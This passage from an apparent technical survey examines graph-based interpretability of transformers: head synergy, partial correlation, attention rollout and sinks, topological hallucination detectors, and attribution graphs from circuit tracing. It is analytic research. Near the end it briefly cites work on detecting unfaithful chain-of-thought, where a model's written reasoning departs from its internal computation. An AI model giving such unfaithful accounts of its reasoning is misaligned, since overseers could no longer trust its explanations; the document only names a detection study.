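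The team also switched off heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, and this changed the model's predictions more than switching them off in random order. In another test, adding noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

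Both results show that the ranking is related to importance. However, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would test whether synergy matters beyond depth.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical problems, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 between-run standard deviations above the random half and about 5 above the redundant half. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. They attribute this to reinforcement learning favouring generalisation over memorisation,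 though here too depth could be responsible.

The team acknowledges that it left out MLP layers and that a vector's length is a crude summary of its content. Two heads could exchange detailed information through the direction of their outputs while the lengths stayed constant. Riedl and Rosas add that the method covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss information that requires three or more heads.

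### What partial correlation would repair

The most common remedy for indirect edges is partial correlation, which measures how two units vary together after removing what other units explain. With one other unit $y$, it is

$$r_{xz\cdot y} = \frac{r_{xz}-r_{xy}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the earlier example, $x$ and $z$ correlated at 0.81 only because each correlated with $y$ at 0.9. Their partial correlation given $y$ is 0, so using partial correlations removes the false edge between them and the triangle it completed.

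In brain imaging, using partial instead of ordinary correlation changes the graph substantially. *An Efficient and Reliable Statistical Method for Estimating Functional Connectivity* compares the two measures for 232 brain regions, averaged over 515 people. Ordinary correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.83, and partial correlations only from −0.03 to 0.18. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* compares graphs that keep the strongest 3% of edges, using data from five people. The ordinary and partial correlation graphs shared at most 62% of their edges, and ordinary correlation gave more clustering and a higher small-world index. However, the same well-known regions had above-average degree and betweenness with either method.

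A threshold can sometimes separate direct from indirect links without this correction. It did so in simulations reported in *Networks*, for networks of 80 nodes whose direct links all had the same strength. A trained transformer is unlikely to meet that condition. Another option is to keep ordinary correlations and change the graph measure. *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* (Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2018) proposes clustering coefficients designed for correlation data.

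Partial correlation requires much more data because it inverts the whole correlation matrix, which is impossible without further assumptions when there are more variables than samples. A single text of at most 1,024 tokens is too short for the 5,120 entries of Qwen2.5-14B, although one could pool thousands of texts. The shortfall is much larger for the Llama-3.2-3B graph, which has 86,016 variables (672 heads with 128 query entries each) and only 400 questions. Partial correlation would be practical in the synergy study, which has about 6,000 tokens and a single number per head.

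Partial correlation removes only the influence of units that are in the graph. If the graph contains attention heads but no MLPs, a signal that an MLP sends to two heads will still link them. Each token's position and identity cause the same problem unless the analyst includes them as variables.

Correcting for too many units in a transformer can also create false edges. Suppose two early heads are independent with equal variance, and a later head's activity is the sum of theirs. Each early head correlates with the later one at 0.71. After correcting for the later head, the two early heads have a partial correlation of −1, because once the sum is known, a higher value for one means a lower value for the other. Later components read sums of what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, so correcting for every component could produce many such edges. To avoid this, the analyst can correct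 each pair of components only for those in earlier layers.

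## Attention maps as graphs of token positions

In an attention graph, the nodes are token positions, and the edge from position $j$ to position $i$ has weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. A head's attention map holds these weights for every pair of positions the head can connect. Attention maps look like a better source of edges than correlations between units, because only attention heads move information between positions, while a correlation does not show that anything passed between two units.

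The nodes in these graphs are token positions rather than parts of the model, so a different text has different nodes. Each head produces a whole graph here, whereas Huang and colleagues treated each head as one node. A hub in such a graph is a token that many other positions attend to. It cannot by itself be a component of a connective core, because a core must consist of parts of the model.

### One head, one layer or the whole model

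GPT-2 small produces 144 attention maps for each text, one per head. Researchers analyse the maps separately, average them over the heads in each layer, or combine them across layers as well.

Averaging across heads can hide a specialised head. Suppose one of 12 heads puts 0.9 of position 40's attention on position 7, and the other 11 put none there. The averaged edge has a weight of 0.075, so a cut-off of 0.1 removes it.

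To combine layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start from the head-averaged attention matrix $W_l$ of each layer $l$ and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}, \qquad \tilde A_1 = A_1$$

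The entry of $\tilde A_l$ for positions $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ at layer $l$, where a path's weight is the product of its edge weights. Attention flow instead treats the edge weights as capacities and computes the maximum flow between two nodes. A single path with edge weights 0.9 and 0.2 contributes 0.18 in rollout and 0.2 in flow. Flow takes much longer to compute, since its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

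Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also tested a pretrained DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, this time using input gradients to measure importance. All three correlations were at most 0.14, so combining layers hardly helped in that model.

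### What softmax and the causal mask fix in advance

The softmax function makes each position's attention weights sum to 1, so every position gives the same total attention, and only the amount it receives can vary. The total over all $N$ positions is always $N$, so the average position receives exactly 1. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) averages heads weighted by their total attention, but notes that this total is $N$ for every standard head, so the result is a plain average.

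The causal mask then determines who can receive it. Suppose a head has learned nothing and each position attends equally to itself and everything before it. Position $i$ gives $1/i$ to each of $i$ positions, so position $j$ receives

$$r_j = \sum_{i=j}^{N}\frac{1}{i}$$

In a text of 100 tokens, position 1 receives a total attention of 5.19, position 50 receives 0.71 and position 100 receives 0.01. Position 1 is a hub with more than five times the average strength solely because of the mask.

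Thresholding this graph leaves a dense core of early positions. The heaviest edges join the earliest positions to each other, because each of these positions spreads its attention over few others. If we keep the strongest 10% of the 4,950 pairs, the 495 edges connect all but one of the pairs among the first 32 positions and leave the other 68 positions isolated. The average clustering coefficient is about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for a random graph of the same density.

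Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask, and they warn that rollout and flow will favour early tokens in models that have one. They recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. A simple way to do this is to multiply position $i$'s attention weights by $i$, so that uniform attention gives every permitted edge a weight of 1. Any randomised comparison graph should keep the mask for the same reason.

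#### Stacking layers strengthens the effect

With more layers, early tokens also influence later ones indirectly, through the positions that attended to them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, ignoring the residual stream, the rollout of every position converges on the first token as depth increases. This holds for any text, provided the weight matrices stay within certain bounds, because softmax never sets a permitted edge to exactly zero.

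Trained models don't behave like this, in large part because of the residual stream. To see how much it matters, let each layer be $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W$, where $\lambda$ is the share given to attention, with the uniform attention from the earlier example. After 12 layers, the rollout for the last of 100 positions splits as follows.

| Input position | Attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | Standard rollout ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Mostly residual ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
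|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 56.7% | 3.6% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 28.6% |

The same attention maps make either the first or the last token dominant, depending on a number the analyst chooses. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a continuous version of this calculation and finds peaks at both the start and the very end in untrained models.

One can also estimate $\lambda$ from the model. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) did this layer by layer in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They compared the resulting rollout with the measured influence of each input position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention-only rollout. Their method beat the fixed half-and-half mix by about as much. However, for models that encode position by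 rotating queries and keys, they also included the value and output matrices, so better estimates of $\lambda$ may not explain the whole improvement.

### Attention sinks

Training also creates a hub, called an attention sink: in many models, most heads send much of their attention to one token that means little, usually the first. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. The share of heads that give this marker at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B.

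Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on very short contexts and common after training on long ones, as this explanation predicts. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the vectors at other positions much more after the team removed the opening marker. The second result is harder to interpret, because removing the marker can break a model that relies on it. In one of the small models, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

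A sink looks like the centre of a network. Suppose every position after the first gives 0.8 of its attention to position 1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all the positions it can see. In the 100-token text, position 1 now receives a total attention of 81, and a cut-off of 0.1 leaves a star centred on position 1. If we ignore direction, the shortest path between any two other positions runs through position 1, so its betweenness is 4,851, the highest possible value.

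The first position can attend only to itself, so it receives no information from the rest of the text and its directed betweenness is 0. If the first token is always the same marker, its vector at each layer is the same for every text. Later positions can read that vector, but it holds no information about what the text contains.

A sink that can attend to the other tokens might do more. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied image models, which have no causal mask, and found two kinds of sink that look alike in an attention map. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head that attended to them added almost nothing to the residual stream. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added a vector with nearly the same direction, but varying size, to every position that attended to them. Their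 effect resembles the broadcast role of Shanahan's core. Removing their contribution changed the final representations, but a contribution shared by every position need not carry information about the particular image.

### A weight is not an amount of information

What a head adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_{OV}\,x_j$$

leaving out bias terms. An attention graph keeps $\alpha_{ij}$ and ignores $f(x_j)$. If one token gets 0.8 of the attention but its vector has length 0.2, it contributes 0.16. Another token with 0.1 of the attention and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4, so the weaker edge carries more.

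*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring an edge by $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the vector after it is multiplied by the attention weight. The paper applied this measure to 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, an older model without a causal mask. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator that marks the end of each paragraph, but the separator's vectors are short before weighting. The rank correlation between attention weight and this unweighted length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors largely cancelled the high attention weights that would have made the separator a hub in a graph of raw weights.

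More frequent words also had shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length. The attention weights showed no such relation (0.06), so a graph of raw weights would not include this effect.

Edges weighted by length no longer have to sum to 1 at each position, but the causal mask still applies. Length is also a limited measure, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may be the same for every text. Length also doesn't measure whether later layers use the head's output.

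### Topological measures of attention maps

Several groups have used the shape of attention graphs to classify text. In an early study, *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) tried to use BERT's attention maps to distinguish human from machine writing. They combined counts of edges, connected components and loops at several thresholds to avoid depending on a single one. A simple classifier using counts of this kind reached 86.9% accuracy on text from the smallest GPT-2, but only 59.6% on product reviews from the largest.

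More recent work tries to detect hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false or that the source material does not support. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) averaged the heads in each layer, kept the strongest 10% of edges and ignored their direction. It then recorded the layers at which each loop in the graph appeared and disappeared, summarised those records in three ways, and trained a classifier on each summary. On a set of generated encyclopedia passages, the best summary had an average AUROC of about 79% over five runs for each of three models, compared with 68–72% for an earlier method based on attention scores. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

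Samaga and colleagues also varied the share of edges they kept. The table gives the AUROC when they counted only loops that lasted at least five layers.

| Edges kept | Persistence image (map of appearances and disappearances) | Persistence entropy (evenness of lifetimes) | Betti curve (number of loops at each stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 74.2% |
| 10% | 73.4% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
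| 20% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 75.8% |

They chose 10% as a balance between accuracy and computing time, although it gave the worst result for two of the three summaries. The differences may be mostly noise. The accuracies reported with these figures are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests a test set of 92 passages. An AUROC from so few passages has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

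It is also unclear what the loops represent. Samaga and colleagues suggest that they could reflect either a stable concept or circular reasoning. But with a causal mask, the loops exist only because the graph ignores direction. Every edge between two positions runs from the earlier to the later, so information can't go around a loop within a layer.

The number of independent loops in any one layer is also nearly fixed in advance. A graph with $N$ nodes, $E$ edges and $c$ connected pieces has $E - N + c$ of them. A connected graph with 100 tokens and 495 edges has 396 loops, whichever tokens the edges join. A connected graph with 200 tokens at the same density has 1,791. The number of edges that change from one layer to the next can vary freely, and the method tracks it. But the classifier could also be using the length of the passage, and the baselines don't include length alone.

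Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, built a separate graph for each head, without averaging heads or applying a threshold. They set the distance between each pair of tokens to 1 minus the attention weight, then found the set of edges with the smallest total distance that connects every answer token to the prompt. A large total suggests that the answer draws little on the prompt. They averaged the score over at most ten heads, chosen with a small set of labelled examples. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC ranged from 60% on one summarisation set to 96% on one set of reading questions.

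In a head with a strong sink, where more than half of each answer token's attention goes to the first token of the prompt, the edges to that first token are always the shortest. This measure's score per answer token is then 1 minus the average attention on the sink, regardless of the shape of the rest of the graph.

In Mistral-7B, the same four attention heads separated hallucinated from supported answers across three datasets, and in Llama-2-7B the same three did. Some of these heads are known to copy text from the prompt. Averaging over heads would have obscured this evidence about parts of the model.

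### Where information can travel, and through which heads

Attention graphs are most useful for tracing routes between positions. If position 40 gives position 7 almost no attention in one head, that head moves very little information from 7 to 40, unless position 7's value vector is unusually long. A large weight is weaker evidence that the head does move information, since the value vector may be short or the same for every text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) makes the same distinction between internal routing, which attention and rollout show, and a token's influence on the prediction.

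A head's maps over many texts can also show when the head moves information. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe's value vector has the largest norm and the opening marker's has the smallest, so the head moves very little information unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

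Attention maps can narrow the search for heads that relay workspace-like content between positions, but the amount of attention a head gives to a sink doesn't show whether the head matters. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores made it worse. Finding out what a route between positions contributes requires changing what passes along it and measuring the effect on the output.

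## Attribution graphs

The edges of an attribution graph are meant to estimate influence, whereas correlations and attention weights only describe what happened inside the model. Edge patching tests whether an edge mattered by changing the signal that passes along it and measuring how the output changes.

### Patching one edge

A language model should prefer singular verbs after "The book on the table" and plural verbs after "The books on the table". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures this preference as $M$, the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

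Suppose we want to test the edge from an early attention head to a later one. We run the model on the plural opening and store what the early head writes to the residual stream. We then run the model on the singular opening, but in the later head's input we replace the early head's contribution with the stored one. Every other component receives its usual input. If $x$ is the singular opening, $x'$ the plural one and $a_e$ the signal on the edge, the edge's score is

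$$S(e) = M\big(x;\ a_e \leftarrow a_e(x')\big) - M(x)$$

If $M$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score is −0.2.

An edge that scores zero may still carry a signal the model depends on. If the early head writes the same thing for both openings, swapping one for the other changes nothing, even if the model would fail without that signal. A core node that sends general-purpose information to the whole network could therefore score close to zero when the two sentences are this similar. Two edges that carry the same signal can also both score zero, because if either is enough, patching one alone leaves $M$ unchanged.

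The procedure is also slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its input, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and output, counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that exact scores require two forward passes per edge for each example. For 1,000 examples, GPT-2 small would need about 65 million passes.

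### Faster estimates and their cut-offs

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important edges by intervening on the parts of a model in turn. Wu and colleagues note that this scales poorly, and researchers soon turned to gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced, estimates every edge's effect with two forward passes and one backward pass:

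$$S(e) \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

EAP then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This is the fixed-density rule again, so it returns $k$ edges even if all the scores are noise. The scores also depend on the output measure. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. That divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

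A gradient-based estimate can also be wrong when the effect is not linear. Suppose $M$ rises one for one with an edge's signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. If the signal is 0 for the plural opening and 2 for the singular one, the true effect has size 1. The estimate is the gradient times the change in signal, so it is 0 using the gradient at the singular opening, which is 0, and 2 using the gradient at the plural opening, which is 1. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Here the average is 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 1.

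This version, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), was still the state of the art in June 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. It gives each step the same weight, although the signal may move much further in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues propose a refinement, CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the signal moved in that step.

To check a set of edges, researchers patch all the others and see how much of the behavior remains. If $Q$ is the change in $M$ between the two inputs, the error is

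$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{selected edges}}}{Q_{\text{full model}}}\right|$$

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues chose the number of edges at which the average of $U$ fell below 0.2. This is a better way to set a cut-off than picking a round number for the density, but it applies only to the task that defines $M$. Their selection also removes every edge that is not on a path from the input to the output.

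### How circuit tracing builds a graph

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated things. Circuit tracing, developed at Anthropic by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025), uses much finer nodes called features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on only a small share of inputs and often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or the intention to name a sport.

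The first step is to train a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When this transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones.

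Half the outputs would therefore be wrong, so the team builds a corrected version for each prompt. The team adds error nodes to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and freezes the attention patterns and the divisors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly and is linear except for the features' activation thresholds.

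The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Each feature node belongs to one token position, so a feature active at three positions gives three nodes. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, either straight along the stream or through attention heads. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

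Most of these edges hardly affect the output, so the next step ranks the nodes by influence. The method takes absolute values and divides each node's incoming weights by their sum. If $A$ now stands for the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of every path between two nodes. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of $B$, averaged over the output tokens by probability if there are several. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

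#### A graph with four nodes

An example graph has one prompt token, two features F and G, and one output token. The prompt token is assigned an activation of 1. F receives an input of 4 and G an input of 2, and both features output their input unchanged.

| Edge | Source activation × virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token → F | 1 × 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Token → G | 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
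| F → G | 4 × 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token → output | 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| F → output | 4 × 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| G → output | 2 × (−1) | −2 | 0.4 |

The output's score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. G has an influence of 0.4. F has an influence of 0.6, with 0.4 direct and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through G. The token has an influence of 1.0, with 0.2 direct, 0.4 through F alone, 0.2 through G alone, and 0.2 through F and then G. The three influences total 2.0. The token and F account for exactly 80% of that total, so pruning removes G.

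But G has the larger effect. Switching G off would raise the output's score from 1 to 3. Switching F off would lower the score only from 1 to 0, because it would also reduce G's activation from 2 to 1. F raises the score directly and lowers it through G, and taking absolute values adds these two effects when they should partly cancel.

Pruning also makes F look more central than it was. Removing G raises F's share of the input to the output node from 40% to two thirds and leaves F as the only feature in the graph.

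### What the method decides in advance

Dividing by the sum of the incoming weights gives every feature and output token an in-strength of 1, while prompt tokens and error nodes have no inputs. As in attention maps, only out-strength can vary. In the example it is 1.7 for the token, 0.9 for F and 0.4 for G. A connective core has to receive influence as well as send it, but the normalised graph can't show that one feature receives more than another. The unnormalised edges do show this difference, since F's total input was twice G's.

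Influence also depends on depth. Each node's incoming shares add up to 1, so they can be treated as the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back from the current node to one of its sources. A node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it.

Now suppose a graph has 20 tokens and ten layers of 20 features, with no error nodes, and every node draws equally on all nodes in earlier layers. When the walk first reaches layer $l$ or below, it is equally likely to land on any of the $20 + 20l$ nodes there. A feature in layer $l$ therefore has influence

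$$\frac{1}{20+20l}$$

which is 2.5% in the first layer and 0.45% in the last. Pruning at 80% keeps every feature in the first four layers, 15 of the 20 in the fifth and none after that, although no feature has a stronger connection to its targets than any other. Real weights are far less even, but a comparison between features should still take their layer into account.

Pruning works back from the output, so it keeps a feature only if that feature contributes to the next token. It would remove a feature that influenced hundreds of others if none of them affected that token. Shanahan's core is supposed to reach most of the network, but these graphs leave out most of what it could reach.

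The number of nodes, and so the density, depends on the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues report the following values for a prompt that asks for the acronym of a made-up organisation. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from non-error nodes, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
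| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same thresholds can give graphs of very different sizes elsewhere. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image generator and also uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. The median pruned graph had 310 nodes when the target feature was in the part of the model that processes the image, and 493 when it was in the part that processes text, even though the text graphs were smaller before pruning.

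#### Hubs that depend on the transcoder

A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so it may replace a chain of similar features that pass a signal along. In the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones, which have a separate set of features for each layer. For a prompt about capital cities, the ordinary transcoder gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer one merged into features in the first layer. A merged feature takes over the outgoing edges of the whole chain, so it can look like a hub even if no single part of the original model has that many connections.

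A larger transcoder can have the opposite effect by splitting one feature into several. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The team often groups related features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym example, one supernode contained six features and another only one, so a supernode's number of connections depends partly on how the analyst grouped the features.

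#### Missing attention heads

The graph has no nodes for attention heads, which appear only within edges, as routes from one feature to another. If a few heads relayed most of the information in the model, they would be obvious candidates for a connective core, but measures computed on the graph's nodes would miss them. Adding up the strength of all the routes through each head could recover part of its role.

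An attribution graph does not show why attention heads attend where they do. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model uses an induction head to predict "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not show why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes the graph essentially useless for many prompts.

Error nodes cause a different gap, because influence that enters the graph through them can't be traced back any further. For one short prompt about patent examiners, 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes when the graph used cross-layer transcoders, compared with 63% when it used ordinary transcoders.

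### Averaging over prompts

Each graph describes how the model produced one token, so supporting a claim about the whole model requires combining many graphs. The simplest way is to average each edge's strength across the graphs, counting it as zero when the edge's source is inactive. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of prompts and one of its outgoing edges has an average strength $\bar w$ on those prompts, the edge's average strength over all prompts is $p\,\bar w$.

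Suppose one feature is active on every prompt and supplies 2% of its targets' input, while another is active on 1% of prompts and supplies 50% when active. Averaged over all prompts, their contributions are 2% and 0.5%, so the first feature looks four times as strongly connected. The first feature might belong to a core, or it might respond to something that every prompt contains, such as a full stop.

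Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out features that are present across a family of prompts, because features such as "this is a math problem" are necessary but rarely interesting. In a search for a core, this would discard the best candidates along with the trivial ones. It would be more useful to report how often each feature is active separately from how strong its connections are when it is active, and to compare each feature with others that are active equally often.

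### Virtual weights and interference

Another way to describe the whole model is to ignore the prompts and use the transcoder's own parameters. If feature $s$ writes the vector $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and feature $t$ reads along the vector $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}$, the virtual weight between them is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

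where the sum covers the layers from $s$ up to the one before $t$. This is the prompt-independent part of an edge. It leaves out routes through attention heads, which depend on the attention pattern.

All the features share one residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Most of these weights are therefore nonzero even between unrelated features, as composition scores are between unrelated heads. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. A feature with 10 million possible partners would have a cosine above 4/64 with about 320 of them by chance, and these could easily outnumber its real connections.

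Interference has no effect if the two features are never active together. The team sampled 1,000 features, computed all the virtual weights between them, and checked which pairs were active together at least once in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that sample. A cut-off that keeps one edge in a million would therefore still include many connections the model may never use.

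One remedy is to study only the features that are active on a narrow task. For two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the connections between them made sense. The other is to scale each virtual weight by how active the source is when the target is active, which the team calls target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{st}$$

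If two features are never active together, the TWERA between them is zero. For one feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest connections by TWERA were much easier to interpret than those with the largest virtual weights.

However, this correction brings back the problem with averages. A source that always has activation 5 and has a virtual weight of 0.01 gets a TWERA of 0.05. A source with a virtual weight of 0.5 that is active, at 5, for only 1% of the target's activity gets a TWERA of 0.025. The constantly active feature gets the stronger edge, although its virtual weight is 50 times smaller. The team also found many tiny virtual weights with large TWERA values. TWERA also misses inhibition, because a feature that always silences another is never active at the same time as it.

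### Using graph statistics to detect errors

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, computed network measures on attribution graphs to find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ordinary transcoders and built a graph for each step of its written solutions, using the software described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). They pruned each graph and recorded the number of nodes, the activity and influence of the features, and topological measures such as density, degree, betweenness and path length. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

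The table gives the AUROC in percent for logic problems, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

| Test set | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier trained on one other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 45.8–61.6 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 55.1–69.6 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 44.4–57.0 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the arrangement of the edges adds little. On arithmetic, removing all the topological measures lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the statistics on individual features lowered it to 88.3, and removing the general statistics, such as the number of nodes and the model's confidence, lowered it to 89.6. The measures overlap, since density depends on the number of nodes, so the topological measures might do better alone than the small drop suggests.

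Length could also explain some of the classifier's advantage, because later steps have more text before them and so tend to have larger graphs. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first mistake, so an incorrect step is always the last one kept from its solution. The advantage held among problems with the same number of operations, but they did not compare the classifier with a method that uses only the step's position.

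The poor results on other datasets are more relevant to whether there is a connective core. A classifier trained on GSM8K did slightly worse than guessing on logic problems, but it should have done reasonably well if mistakes disrupted a central structure that all reasoning depends on. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on all three datasets did about as well as one trained only on the dataset being tested, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but the patterns do appear to differ.

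The result also depends on which token the graph is built at. The figures above use the last token of each step. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the last token before the step, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 92.5 to 86.0.

In one case, researchers used an attribution graph to trace an arithmetic mistake to a last-layer feature related to multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add first, as it should have, and reach the right answer. This supports that feature's role in the graph, but it is not evidence about hubs, since a feature can change an output without being connected to many other nodes.

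*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds attribution graphs for selected tokens to find written reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation. *ADAG* (2026) builds them from the model's own neurons, which avoids the choices involved in training a transcoder.

### How stable the graphs are

If a core exists, the edges between its members should appear in graphs for many different inputs. Studies usually measure the overlap between two sets of edges with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of equal size that share two thirds of their edges score 0.5. Two random sets that each contain 1% of all edges score about 0.005.

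Wu and colleagues found the important edges in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples of the singular–plural task, written with different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap in important edges within each group and almost none between them. The important edges also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. Training models with sparse weights, which might have forced them to reuse the same edges, did not clearly remove this dependence.

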